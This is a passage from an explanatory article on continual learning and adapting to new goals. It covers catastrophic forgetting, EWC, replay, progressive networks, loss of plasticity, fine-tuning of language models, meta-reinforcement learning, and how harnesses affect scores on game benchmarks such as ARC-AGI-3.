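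Even when the first attempt at a new task is imperfect, the transformed representation is a good starting point for learning. Lampinen and McClelland froze all the weights of the network that calculated polynomials and adjusted only the task representation for each new formula. The network accumulated a total error of 24.6 before mastering the new tasks when it started from the transformed representation, compared with 192.9 when it started from the next best option, the average of all the representations it had learned. As with the new rule inputs in Driscoll and colleagues' networks, this learning can't damage older tasks because it doesn't change the shared weights.

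## Adding tasks one after another

Adjusting a task representation is enough when the shared weights already hold the skills a new task needs. Otherwise, training has to change those weights, which can erase what the network learned before. Researchers call this loss catastrophic forgetting, and continual learning tries to avoid it while training a network on new tasks. Taking up a goal at will, as a person can, is a different problem, since it involves no training first. The two are easy to confuse because solving either would produce a system that can do many things.

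### Two goals and one weight

The betting game, in which the bet is wx and the network needs w = 1 to win and w = −1 to lose, shows how forgetting happens. Suppose the network has learned to win and now trains only on losing. The error is (w + 1)², and with a learning rate of 0.1 each update is

w ← w − 0.1 × 2(w + 1).

Over four updates, the weight moves from 1 to 0.6, 0.28, 0.02 and then −0.18, so the network already leans towards betting low on a strong hand. The update doesn't include the error for winning, so nothing counteracts the change.

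In this version, no single weight could serve both goals. *Experience Replay for Continual Learning* (Rolnick, Ahuja and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes such interference from forgetting. Learning to drive on the left and on the right at the same time causes interference. Forgetting can happen even when the tasks are compatible, as when someone learns to drive and then doesn't drive for a long time.

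A second weight, v, that acts only when the goal is to lose makes the two goals compatible. The bet is then wx for winning and (w + v)x for losing, and w = 1 and v = −2 are right for both. But a network that has just learned to win starts from w = 1 and v = 0, and training on losing moves both weights equally, because both affect the losing bet equally. Training stops at w = 0 and v = −1. The network then loses perfectly, but when it is supposed to win, it makes the same middling bet on every hand.

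### Protecting important weights

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) makes it harder to change the weights that old tasks depend on. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, took the idea from brains. When a mouse learns a skill, some connections between its neurons grow and stay enlarged, and erasing them erases the skill. EWC works like this:

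1. Train the network on task A and record each weight's final value, θ*ᵢ.
2. Estimate how much the network's output on task A depends on each weight. This estimate, Fᵢ, comes from the Fisher information matrix.
3. Train on task B, but minimize

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)².

L_B is the error on task B, and λ sets how much the old task matters compared with the new one. The sum pulls each weight back toward its old value, as a spring would, and pulls harder on the more important weights. For a third task, the program adds another sum of the same kind.

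The formula comes from Bayes' rule. A probability distribution over the weights' values contains all the information that task A's data provides about them. EWC approximates that distribution with a bell curve for each weight, and the curve is narrow where F is large.

In the betting game, v has no effect on winning, so its F is 0 and it has no spring. Training on losing then leaves w at 1 and moves v to −2, which solves both tasks. Springs of equal stiffness would do worse. If λF were 4 for both weights, training would stop at w = 0.5 and v = −0.5, so the network would bet weakly when the goal is to win and make a middling bet when the goal is to lose. Kirkpatrick and colleagues saw the same problem in networks learning to read handwritten digits, with the pixels shuffled differently for each task. Equal springs partly protected the first task but left little room to learn the second, while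 EWC let the networks learn the second task and retain the first.

They also tested EWC on Atari games, using agents based on the DQN. Each agent played ten games, one at a time for long stretches, and sometimes returned to earlier ones. Each game was scored from 0 for random play to a maximum of 1 for human-level play, so the highest possible total was 10. With ordinary training, the total never reached 1. With EWC, the agents learned several games but scored lower in total than ten separate DQNs. They also had other help, including a larger network, a few weights reserved for each game, and a program that recognised which game was on the screen.

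One weakness was the estimate of importance. When Kirkpatrick and colleagues disturbed only weights that F rated as irrelevant, the agent's score still fell.

### Replaying old experience

Another remedy is to keep some old data and mix it with the new. If the betting network trains on winning hands and losing hands together, the total error is smallest at w = 1 and v = −2, so the network learns both goals without a penalty for changing its old weights.

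Replay is harder in reinforcement learning, because the stored actions come from an older policy. The method in Rolnick and colleagues' article, CLEAR, deals with this as follows:

1. It stores what the agent saw, what it did, the reward, and the probability μ(a) that the policy gave to each action a at the time.
2. It trains on equal amounts of new and stored experience, and reweights the stored steps to allow for the change in policy.
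3. On stored steps, it also penalizes the network for departing from its old estimates of value and its old action probabilities. If π is the current policy, the second penalty is the KL divergence,

KL(μ‖π) = Σ μ(a) log [μ(a) / π(a)],

which is 0 when the two policies agree and grows as they move apart.

The main test used three tasks in three-dimensional mazes. The scores are averages over the whole of training, and each task had the same amount of experience in every row:

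| Training | Exploring | Collecting objects | Keys and doors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate network for each task | 29.2 | 8.8 | 19.9 |
| One network, all tasks together | 32.4 | 8.8 | 20.6 |
| One network, tasks in turn | 18.0 | 5.0 | 10.9 |
| One network, tasks in turn, with CLEAR | 31.4 | 8.0 | 18.1 |

One network learned all three tasks together about as well as separate networks did, so the low scores in the third row come from forgetting rather than interference between tasks. CLEAR recovered most of the lost performance.

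Kirkpatrick and colleagues had called replay impractical for large numbers of tasks because the store of memories would have to grow with each one. Rolnick and colleagues found that storing 5 million of the 900 million frames worked nearly as well as storing 450 million. That weakens the objection, although the test covered only three tasks. On a sequence of six Atari games, CLEAR did much better than EWC, and it didn't need a signal that the game had changed. Agents with no protection against forgetting forgot badly on these games but quickly regained their old scores when a game came back, so part of the old skill had probably survived in the weights.

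### Adding a network for each task

The surest way to protect old weights is never to change them. Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Progressive Neural Networks*, train one network on the first task, fix its weights, and add a new network for the second. Each layer of the new network receives input from the layer below it and from the matching layer of the old network:

h = f(W h_new + U h_old).

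Here h_new and h_old are the activity of those two lower layers, and training adjusts only W and U. The new network can use the old one's features or ignore them. A third network would receive input from both earlier ones, and so on. The betting game is a very small case of this if w stays fixed at 1 and training changes only v.

A progressive network can't forget, but it has to be told which task it is doing, and its number of weights grows roughly with the square of the number of tasks. *Progress & Compress* (Schwarz, Luketina and colleagues, 2018) reports results on 50 alphabets of handwritten characters. A progressive network with 108 million weights recognised 86.5% of characters correctly, while 50 separate networks with only 5.7 million weights in total recognised 88.3%.

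Schwarz and colleagues' method uses two networks of fixed size. The first learns the new task freely while also using the second's features, as in a progressive network. The second then learns to imitate the first, with a form of EWC to protect what it learned from earlier tasks. This system had about 660,000 weights and reached 70.3% after one pass through the alphabets, compared with 26.2% for a single network with no protection.

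### How much old games helped with new ones

Remembering old games is useful in itself, but a flexible player should also find new games easier. Kirkpatrick and colleagues did not measure this on Atari. Rusu and colleagues did, with agents that had learned up to three games (Seaquest, River Raid and Pong) and then trained on one of twelve others. They compared the average score during training with that of a network that started from scratch:

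| Method | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 100% | 100% |
| Retrain only the output layer | 41% | 21% |
| Retrain all the weights | 133% | 110% |
| Progressive network, one earlier game | 132% | 112% |
| Progressive network, three earlier games | 141% | 116% |

Progressive networks helped on eight of the twelve games and hurt on two. The medians are much lower than the means, so a few games account for much of the benefit. The worst results came from networks that relied entirely on old visual features and learned no new ones. These figures are averages over the best three of 25 runs.

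Schwarz and colleagues used six games and measured the score at the end of training on a new one, as a percentage of what a network trained on that game alone achieved:

| Method | After 1 earlier game | After 3 | After 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress & Compress, before the imitation step | 127% | 125% | 128% |
| Retrain all the weights | 117% | 117% | 98% |
| EWC | 55% | 53% | 54% |

EWC protected old games but learned new ones much less well. The build-up of penalties from one task to the next, which Schwarz and colleagues blame, can't be the whole explanation, because the score on new games was already down to 55% after a single earlier game and hardly changed after that. EWC hinders new learning less when tasks are alike. In a set of similar mazes, a version of EWC learned new ones better than a network starting from scratch. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) repeated the digit experiments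 in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* and found that EWC slowed new learning only slightly.

Rolnick and colleagues trained an agent with CLEAR on a sequence of maze tasks, inserting a fourth task at various points. The agent learned this task equally well wherever it came, so the earlier training neither helped nor hindered it.

Even in the best of these results, the agents gained an advantage in training but still had to learn each new game. Rusu and colleagues allowed their agents as many as 40 million decisions in each game. The new tasks were also different games, a larger change than a new goal in a familiar game. An agent that had kept every skill it learned from Frostbite's ordinary goal would still need a way to apply those skills to the goal of 300 points.

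### Losing the ability to learn

Long training can also make a network worse at learning anything new. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues demonstrated this in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), using ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. Each task was to distinguish two of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, such as cats and houses, and there are about half a million such pairs. For each task, they trained the network on 1,200 pictures, going through the set 250 times, and then tested it on 200 others. The tests covered only the current task, so forgetting earlier tasks could not lower the score.

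The network was up to 88% accurate on the early tasks. The tasks did not get harder, but by the 2,000th it was doing little better than a linear network, which has no hidden layers, and with some learning rates it was doing worse.

In a second experiment, a larger network learned 100 categories of pictures, five at a time, and kept training on the earlier categories. At first it did better than a network retrained from scratch at each stage, so the earlier learning helped. After 40 categories it fell behind, and by 100 its accuracy was 5% lower.

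The problem also appears in reinforcement learning. Dohare and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot with PPO and changed the friction of the floor every 2 million steps. The robot walked well until the first change, then did worse after each one. When they kept the friction constant, the robot improved for about 3 million steps, then its performance collapsed, and after 20 million steps it was failing every time.

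Inside these networks, many units had stopped responding to almost any input, and others had become too similar to add much. The remedy, continual backpropagation, resets a few of the least useful units during training. It keeps a running score for each unit,

u ← 0.99u + 0.01 |h| Σ|w|,

where h is the unit's output and the sum is over its outgoing weights. A unit with a low score contributes little to the next layer. The program gives it new random input weights and sets its outgoing weights to 0, so the reset unit doesn't disturb the network at first. New units are safe from another reset until they have had time to learn. In the experiment with 100 categories, the program replaced about one of the last layer's 512 units every 200 updates, and the loss of plasticity disappeared. With a mild penalty on large weights added, the method also kept the robot walking.

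Dohare and colleagues used fairly small networks because such a thorough study would have been too expensive with a large language model. They note that a network may lose no plasticity over a small number of tasks. Retraining one network on each of the eleven Frostbite goals in turn might therefore cause little trouble, but the robot on the unchanging floor shows that having few tasks does not guarantee that a network will keep its plasticity.

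### What fine-tuning does to large models

Language models are "typically static after deployment", according to *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, mainly at Meta, 2025), meaning that their weights no longer change. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, Google, 2025) compares them to people with anterograde amnesia, who keep their old memories but can't form lasting new ones. Such a model can use what it learned in training and the text it is given, but the text doesn't change its weights.

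Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a narrower task. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate answers that someone supplies. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers, and training makes the successful ones more likely. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared the two methods by fine-tuning a language model of 3 billion weights on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools, then testing it on unrelated abilities, including general knowledge, programming and following instructions.

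Reinforcement learning left these abilities almost unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar scores on the new tasks but damaged the old abilities, most of all after training on mathematics. The researchers found the same difference between the two methods when they trained a robot model to pick up a can and tested it on opening and closing drawers.

Their explanation is that reinforcement learning changes the model's behaviour less. Suppose someone asks a model for an even number, and it says 2 with probability 60%, 4 with probability 20% and 3 with probability 20%. Reinforcement learning can succeed just by removing the 3, which leaves 2 at 75% and 4 at 25%. Supervised fine-tuning on example answers that all happen to be 4 also teaches the model to stop saying 2, although 2 is correct.

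Shenfeld and colleagues measured the change with KL(π₀‖π), calculated only on the new task, where π₀ is the model before fine-tuning and π is the model afterwards. This measure accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small network that classified digits as odd or even, and 71% in the language models. The size of the change in the weights predicted forgetting much less well, even when the researchers weighted it by Fisher information, as EWC does. That may help explain why EWC can restrict a network's learning without fully preventing forgetting.

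Two further tests support the explanation. A version of reinforcement learning that ignored wrong answers caused as little forgetting as the ordinary version, while a method that penalized wrong answers but trained on supplied text caused about as much as supervised fine-tuning. Forgetting therefore depended on whether the model trained on its own answers. In the digit task, supervised fine-tuning caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning when the researchers chose the correct labels closest to the network's existing behaviour.

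Shenfeld and colleagues don't know why a larger shift on the new task harms old abilities, and they didn't test the largest models. Their explanation also suggests that reinforcement learning, though gentler on old abilities, is least useful when the model lacks the new fact or skill altogether. It strengthens answers the model already gives some of the time, so a model that never produces the right answer earns no reward.

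### Changing fewer weights

To add missing facts, researchers have tried training only a small set of weights. The most common method is LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small extra matrices. Lin and colleagues taught 1,000 trivia facts, one after another, to a model with 1.3 billion weights. Its score on a separate set of questions fell by 89% after ordinary fine-tuning and by 71% with LoRA. LoRA can cause forgetting even though the original weights stay the same, because the extra matrices affect every answer. Switching them off would restore the old model, but then someone has to decide when to use them, as with a progressive network.

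With Lin and colleagues' own method, the score fell by only 11%. They replace one layer of the model with a memory of a million slots, of which each piece of text uses very few. To learn a new fact, the program:

1. counts how often the new text uses each slot;
2. gives each slot a score equal to its share of those uses times log[(N + 1) / (n + 1)], where N is the number of batches in a sample of ordinary text and n is the number of those batches that use the slot;
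3. trains the 500 slots with the highest scores and leaves all other weights alone.

A memory slot that every batch of ordinary text uses scores 0, so it never ranks above another slot. The method resembles EWC, but it changes only a few weights instead of restraining all of them to different degrees. The comparison is slightly uneven because each method used the training procedure that suited it best, but the memory method still forgot less when all of them used the same one. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds memory layers to models that are already trained, and again finds little forgetting. These tests mostly cover facts, so they are weaker evidence that the method can add a skill.

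Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, looked for the weights where forgetting happens by training language models on new text while holding different parts fixed. They traced most of the forgetting to the weights that score how likely each word or word fragment is to come next, and specifically to the scores for those that rarely appear in the new text. A small change to the training procedure removed 39% to 68% of the forgetting in models of up to 12 billion weights, without reducing what they learned. Repairing the same weights after training recovered less than 5%.

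The older remedies have had mixed results at this scale. *Fisher-Guided Submodular Data Selection for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that EWC reduced forgetting only by badly limiting new learning, much as it had on Atari. Choosing which new texts to train on worked better and caused less than half as much forgetting as the next-best method. Replay still works well, and Han and colleagues removed about 80% of the forgetting in one test by combining it with their own change. But Lin and colleagues point out that a model has to rehearse more material as it gains experience, and that modern models go through several rounds of training, each with something to preserve.

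Behrouz and colleagues propose a design in which parts of a network learn at different speeds. In an ordinary language model, one part adapts to each new text and the rest never changes after training. Their model, Hope, adds parts that change at speeds between these two extremes. The faster parts pick up new material but soon lose it, while the slower ones keep it for longer and can restore some of what the faster ones forget. The team reports promising results on learning a new language and on adding categories one after another, but presents Hope as a proof of concept.

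Continual learning already has practical uses in smaller systems. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) tested it on five years of data from Bosch, where a program has to predict maintenance needs for 25 product configurations. New configurations keep arriving while old ones stay in production, and the factory can't store all its sensor data. Continual learning reduced cost measures by more than 40% compared with the alternatives.

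### When a new goal needs new learning

A perfect solution to forgetting would not let a system pursue new goals without training. With enough replay, one network could learn to win at Frostbite, then to lose, then to stop at 300 points, and remain good at all three. But a fourth goal would require training, just as the first three did.

Taking up a new goal does not always require learning, either. A planner that can predict the score after each jump can aim for 300 points without further training. Even if it forgot that attempt, it could plan the next one just as well.

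Both problems arise together when a goal depends on knowledge or skill the system lacks. Suppose an agent has always stayed out of the igloo, and someone asks it for 3,000 points. It may not know that entering earns a bonus, or it may be unable to cross the floes quickly enough to finish building the igloo. Either way, it has to learn without losing what it could already do, such as stopping at 300 points.

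A change in the environment creates the same need, because knowledge that was once correct becomes wrong. NYU CDS's *Ying Wang introduces world model that keeps learning after training* (2026) describes a world model for robots that adjusts during planning when, for example, an object turns out to be lighter than expected. Rolnick and colleagues warn that any method for preventing forgetting can do harm when the available actions change, and that agents may need to forget selectively.

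Training for one goal can also damage a system's ability to take up others. This mattered little for the DQN, which could pursue only one goal anyway. A language model that follows instructions can attempt many tasks without further training, and Shenfeld and colleagues included this general ability among those they tested for damage. Developers have to be more careful when they add to a system that is already more flexible.

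A system can sometimes look up a missing fact when it needs it, so the fact doesn't always have to be stored in the weights. It is harder to supply a missing skill this way. Someone who reads exactly how to juggle three balls still has to practise, so even people can take up a goal at will only if they already have the skills for it.

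## Adapting with the weights fixed: meta-learning and language models

A network can also learn something new without changing its weights if it has a memory that lasts from one attempt to the next. A recurrent network holds this memory in its activity, and a language model holds it in the text it has read and written so far. Researchers call this in-context learning, and they call ordinary training in-weight learning.

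Suppose the network in the betting game no longer receives the cue c, which indicated whether to win (1) or lose (−1), but does receive the reward from its last bet. If a high bet on a strong hand earns a negative reward, the goal is probably to lose. A network that stores c = −1 in its activity can bet correctly from the next hand on. In-weight learning would instead take many small updates and could cause forgetting.

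In-context learning also has limits. The network loses what it learned when its memory is cleared, and it can draw only the kinds of conclusions that training has prepared it for. A network trained only to win would not have learned to treat a negative reward as a sign that the goal had changed.

### Learning from reward within a few attempts

Meta-learning trains a network to adapt in this way by giving it a great many tasks. Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, used reinforcement learning to produce a network that itself behaves like a reinforcement learning program. Their method works like this:

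1. The program picks a task at random, such as a maze with a target somewhere in it, and clears the network's activity.
2. The network attempts the task several times. At each step it receives the observation, its own last action, the reward, and a signal that marks the end of an attempt. Its activity carries over from one attempt to the next.
3. An ordinary reinforcement learning method adjusts the weights to increase the total reward over all the attempts together.
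4. After training, the weights stay fixed. When the network meets a new task, only its activity changes.

The survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the weight changes as slow learning and the changes in activity as fast adaptation. It also explains that the network learns to explore without an explicit reward for exploring because information gained in an early attempt raises the reward in later ones, and step 3 counts the reward from all of them.

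In the five-square corridor, suppose the reward is at square 1 in half of the tasks and at square 5 in the other half. The agent plays two games of each task, starting from square 3. An agent without memory finds the reward half the time whichever way it walks, so it averages 1 over the two games. An agent with memory can go left in the first game and, if it finds nothing there, go right in the second. It averages 0.5 in the first game and 1 in the second, or 1.5 in total. Nobody has to program this strategy, because training reinforces behaviour that earns more reward.

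Duan and colleagues first tested the network on slot machines that each paid out with a fixed but unknown probability. Given ten plays on five machines, the network won 6.7 times on average, matching the best hand-designed method. With 500 plays on 50 machines, it won 438.9 times, compared with 463.7 for a strategy close to the theoretical best. When the researchers trained the same network to imitate that strategy, it did just as well as the strategy. The network could therefore carry out the better strategy, but training by reward had not produced it.

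They then tried small mazes, with 1,000 layouts for training and another 1,000 for testing. The agent saw each maze from the inside and had two attempts at it. It took 52.4 steps on average to reach the target on its first attempt and 39.1 on its second. When it was allowed five attempts, the last three took between 42 and 44 steps, so it kept most of its improvement beyond the two attempts it had trained for. In larger mazes, the average fell from 180 steps on the first attempt to 152 on the second. The agent sometimes forgot where the target was and searched for it again, and in 29% of the larger mazes its second route was longer than its first. These figures come from the best of several training runs, whose results varied a great deal.

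This agent could pursue a new target after finding it once, without any change to its weights. But the goal in every training maze was to reach the target. Nothing in its training would have prepared it to detect that it was being rewarded for avoiding the target instead.

### The Adaptive Agent

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), by a team at DeepMind, applied the same idea to a far wider range of tasks. The team's Adaptive Agent, or AdA, acts in XLand, a simulated 3D world with more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks. Each task combines a landscape, some objects, a goal, and rules for what happens when objects meet. For example, a yellow sphere and a black cube might turn into a purple cube when they come close together. The designers can hide all or part of a rule from the agent.

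An attempt lasts between 10 and 40 seconds, after which the world resets but the agent keeps its memory. Suppose the goal requires a purple cube and there isn't one. On its first attempt, the agent might bring two objects together and see both disappear, which makes the goal impossible until the reset. On its second, it can avoid that pair and try another. Once it has produced the purple cube, it can use later attempts to look for a quicker way. The team observed this sequence of exploration, success and refinement in tasks that AdA had never trained on.

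During training, the agent had between one and six attempts at each task. Most random tasks are too easy or too hard to teach the agent anything, so the program selected tasks on which the agent could still improve. One check compared the agent's score with that of a player who did nothing. An ordinary recurrent network could not adapt in XLand, while a transformer, which can look back directly at many earlier moments, did best. The finished agent adapted to unfamiliar tasks about as quickly as trained human players.

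AdA received its goal as an input, in a code that the designers had invented for XLand, so they could not have given it a goal that the code could not express. It had to infer how the world behaved. It is therefore stronger evidence about adapting to new rules than about adapting to new goals.

### Adding goals that training left out

Meta-learning usually requires someone to write many reward functions and environments. Behavioural foundation models, such as the forward-backward method, learn without any reward functions but assume that the environment never changes. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, which a team mainly at the University of Texas published in November 2026, tries to combine the strengths of both approaches.

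The team first compared the two approaches in a grid world where they could rearrange the squares and change the reward for standing on each one. The meta-learning agent handled new combinations of arrangement and reward well only after training on many of both. The behavioural foundation model handled new rewards in one arrangement, but its performance collapsed once training included several arrangements.

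The combined method, MetaBFM, has a network that estimates from recent experience how the current environment works. It also has a policy with two dials, α and β, that someone can set after training. The policy looks for actions with a high value of

(1 − α) Q_SF + α Q_R.

Q_SF is the value the successor features give for a task vector z, which the agent infers from the rewards it receives while playing. Q_R is learned in training from a mixture of two rewards, with weight β on the reward for the training task and 1 − β on a reward for discovering something new. With α and β both at 0, the agent behaves like a behavioural foundation model. With both at 1, it is an ordinary meta-learning agent, and with α at 1 and β at 0, it only explores.

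In the most relevant test, the researchers trained agents on 10,000 versions of a two-legged walker, with different bodies and friction, but rewarded them only for walking forward. They then rewarded walking backward, crouching, or walking in a crouch. The ordinary meta-learning agent received these rewards as it moved but failed to adapt to them. MetaBFM, with both dials at 0, kept improving at all three tasks well beyond the two attempts per task it had trained for. An agent that can learn from rewards in context may therefore be almost as tied to its training goals as the DQN, unless training gives it some way to represent other goals.

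On a benchmark of robot-arm skills, MetaBFM matched ordinary meta-learning on the 45 training tasks but failed on all five held-out tasks, whichever settings the researchers used. It can also adapt slowly. In a navigation test with targets in an area excluded from training, it kept improving for more than 20 attempts. In Frostbite, a player aiming for 300 points would receive only one informative reward per game, so learning the goal from rewards could take many games.

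### Pursuing a goal stated in words

Telling an agent what to do is quicker. A language model can accept almost any goal stated in a sentence, with no further training. But it may not be able to achieve that goal, work out a goal that nobody has told it, or drop one it has been pursuing. Researchers have tested these three abilities separately, with different results.

*SIMA 2* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes an agent that follows instructions in three-dimensional video games. The agent is the language model Gemini, fine-tuned on recordings of people playing and then trained by reward. It sees the screen and writes text that a program turns into key presses and mouse movements. Because Gemini already knows language, the agent can follow instructions that don't resemble those in the recordings. When told to go to the house "colored like a ripe tomato", it went to the red one. It also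 understood an instruction given as a picture of an axe followed by a picture of a tree.

The team tested SIMA 2 in two games it had not trained on, Minecraft and a Viking survival game called ASKA. It completed tasks in 26 of 50 Minecraft categories, and its predecessor did so in two. These counts are not success rates, because each category had 15 different starting points. People who had never played either game succeeded on about 19% of a sample of the Minecraft tasks and 32% of a sample from ASKA. The team warns against comparing these figures too closely with the agent's, because people often ran out of time while the agent tended to explore badly. ASKA, which came out in 2024, is the fairer test, because the internet is full of text about Minecraft and that game was hardly new to Gemini.

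Without the extra training, the small version of Gemini succeeded only 3.2% of the time in the ten environments that SIMA 2 trained on, and a larger version succeeded 7.0% of the time. These models could read the instructions but lacked the ability to carry them out with a keyboard and mouse. The team concluded that this ability doesn't emerge from training on text and pictures and requires its own training.

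A year later, that conclusion looks too general. *Auriga Technical Report* (2026), by the company StellarEdge AI, reports that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general-purpose model, controlled simulated robot arms while its weights stayed fixed. The 42 tasks included hanging up mugs and building a tower. Astra received an instruction and camera pictures but no demonstration, and had one attempt. It succeeded 22.5% of the time with the benchmark's own harness and 57.7% of the time, across 6,300 attempts, with the company's harness, Auriga. TheSECOND result was higher than that of every other system on the benchmark, including networks trained specifically for robots.

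Auriga measures where objects are and shows the model a preview of each movement while the simulation is paused. It then carries out the movement, stops the arm if something goes wrong, and reports the error so that the model can try something else. To test how much of the difficulty came from controlling the arm, the company also let Astra move objects directly along a path it chose. On a sample of 210 attempts, success rose to 76.2%, compared with 59.2% for Auriga and 22.5% for the ordinary harness. Astra usually planned the task correctly, and most of its failures with the ordinary harness came from small physical errors, such as missing a grasp by a few millimetres.

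The model had no practice and its weights never changed, but the company learned from failed attempts as it improved Auriga through 13 versions, and it measured an earlier version on the same 42 tasks. The finished harness also succeeded on 73.2% of attempts at 50 tasks in a different benchmark, so the improvements weren't confined to the tasks that prompted them. Unlike SIMA 2, Astra also had no time limit on thinking before each movement, an advantage it would lose in Frostbite.

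### Working out a goal that nobody has stated

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a player can discover what counts as winning. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation describes 135 games played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares. The player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a square, and nothing on the screen moves until the player acts. A model is told only that it is playing a game and should win. The games contain no letters, numbers or recognisable pictures, and their designers avoided resemblances to existing games. Each game has several levels. The first is easy enough to teach the basics, and later ones require the player to combine what it has learned.

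The foundation tested candidate games on 486 members of the public in San Francisco. Ten people attempted each game without instructions, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them finished every level. The statement that people can solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least two people finished each game, not that a typical player could finish them all. Half of all attempts took less than 7.4 minutes.

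A score of 100% means something else again, because scoring depends on the number of actions. If a good human player finished a level in h actions and the model takes a actions, the model's score for that level is

min(1.15, h / a)².

A model that needs 20 actions where the person needed 10 scores 25%, and one that needs 100 scores 1%. Unfinished levels score 0, and later levels count for more. The human standard is the median player among those who completed the level, or the less efficient of the middle two if their number is even, so people who gave up don't lower it.

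When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5% on the 55 private games that the foundation uses to test commercial models. The newer GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 scored 0.43% and 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. GPT-5.6 Sol then reached 7.8%, and by the end of July Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

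ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, gives these scores for GPT-6 Astra on the private games with two different harnesses:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard harness and 100% with the adapted one, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Astra took fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. While playing, it wrote down the rules of each game as short logical statements and invented its own shorthand for tracking the state.

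In eight months, models went from failing these games almost completely to learning them in fewer actions than most people need, without changing their weights during play. They are still expensive to use, as the 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 a game if Astra played each of the 55 games once. ARC Prize notes that the games are predictable and have fixed goals, unlike much of the real world.

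### What the harness changes

Both columns in the table come from the same model with the same weights. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why the harness matters so much. OpenAI's models reason privately before they act. The standard harness deleted this reasoning after every action, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again on each turn from its past moves and brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness deleted the oldest moves as well.

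OpenAI changed two settings to match how it runs its models in its own products. It kept the private reasoning from turn to turn, and it replaced deletion with compaction, in which the model summarises a long history and continues from the summary. On the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48% on these games.

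In the terms of *RL²*, the standard harness cleared much of the network's memory after every step and left only a few notes, which made it hard for the model to adapt in context. The table fits this explanation, since extra reasoning raised Astra's score a good deal with the standard harness but made almost no difference with the adapted one. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* adds that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapted harness with its reasoning turned off. Presumably a model needs less reasoning on each turn when it can apply conclusions it has already reached instead of working out the game again.

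OpenAI has an interest in the higher figure, but ARC Prize ran Astra with both harnesses and now publishes both results. ARC Prize had previously objected to special harnesses, with good reason, because they can contain their designers' own ideas about how to play. In one public game, a harness that university researchers had developed on three other games raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%, but in another it left the score at 0%. The adapted harness preserves only what the model itself has worked out, so it seems the better measure of what the model can learn.

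Using different harnesses makes scores harder to compare. TNW points out that many reports set Astra's 99.9%, from the adapted harness, beside Sol's 7.8%, from the standard one. With the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%. François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, told The Decoder that different settings for different companies create "a potential parity issue" but are acceptable if the settings and costs are public. Sol's results vary even more widely. On the public games, it scored 13.3% with the standard harness and 38.3% with OpenAI's settings, while Rodionov's coding agent, which he built for ARC-AGI-3, used the same model to complete every level.

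### How people and models discover the rules

People and models with equal scores may still learn differently. In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) asked people to think aloud while playing the public ARC-AGI-3 games. They collected 144 successful games from 64 people and compared them with 250 published records of language models playing the same games.

People and models both used prior knowledge. One person thought an object was a pipe like those in the Mario games, then dropped the idea when it didn't behave like one. One model compared a game to peg solitaire. Such analogies appeared in 26% of the human games and 22% of the models' successful ones. People and models also sometimes guessed a rule, or the goal, before they had seen any direct evidence for it. In one game, a player decided that a green square was the destination and headed for it nine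 moves before reaching it. People made such early guesses for 4% of the rules they recognised, and five versions of the model agents did so for 7% to 11%.

The clearest difference between people and models was how precisely they described the rules. Half of the human games included a rough description, such as that an enemy follows the player, without details like how far behind it stays. Only 14% of the models' successful games did. Models often worked out exact positions and timings instead. People also explored more often without a particular idea to test.

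These comparisons are imperfect because players who think aloud leave a lot unsaid, and a vague remark may hide a precise idea. The human records also include only successful games, and GPT-5.6 Sol did much of the classification, although the researchers' checks found few errors. Still, the records make it unlikely that models pass the test just by trying moves until something works. In their successful games, the models drew 593 wrong conclusions about the rules and later corrected 451 of them.

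### Casual games in early 2026

*AI GameStore* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, February 2026) reports a less flattering comparison. A language model wrote simplified versions of 100 popular games from Apple's App Store and Steam, and people tested and corrected them. Then 106 people each played ten of the games, for two minutes per game. Tenenbaum and Gershman, who helped write the Frostbite article, were on the team.

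Seven models played the same games. The game paused every second while the model used recent pictures and its own notes to choose its next moves. The best model averaged 8.5% of the median human score, and the models took at least 12 times as long as people to play. They did worst in games that required memory, planning, or working out how the game behaved.

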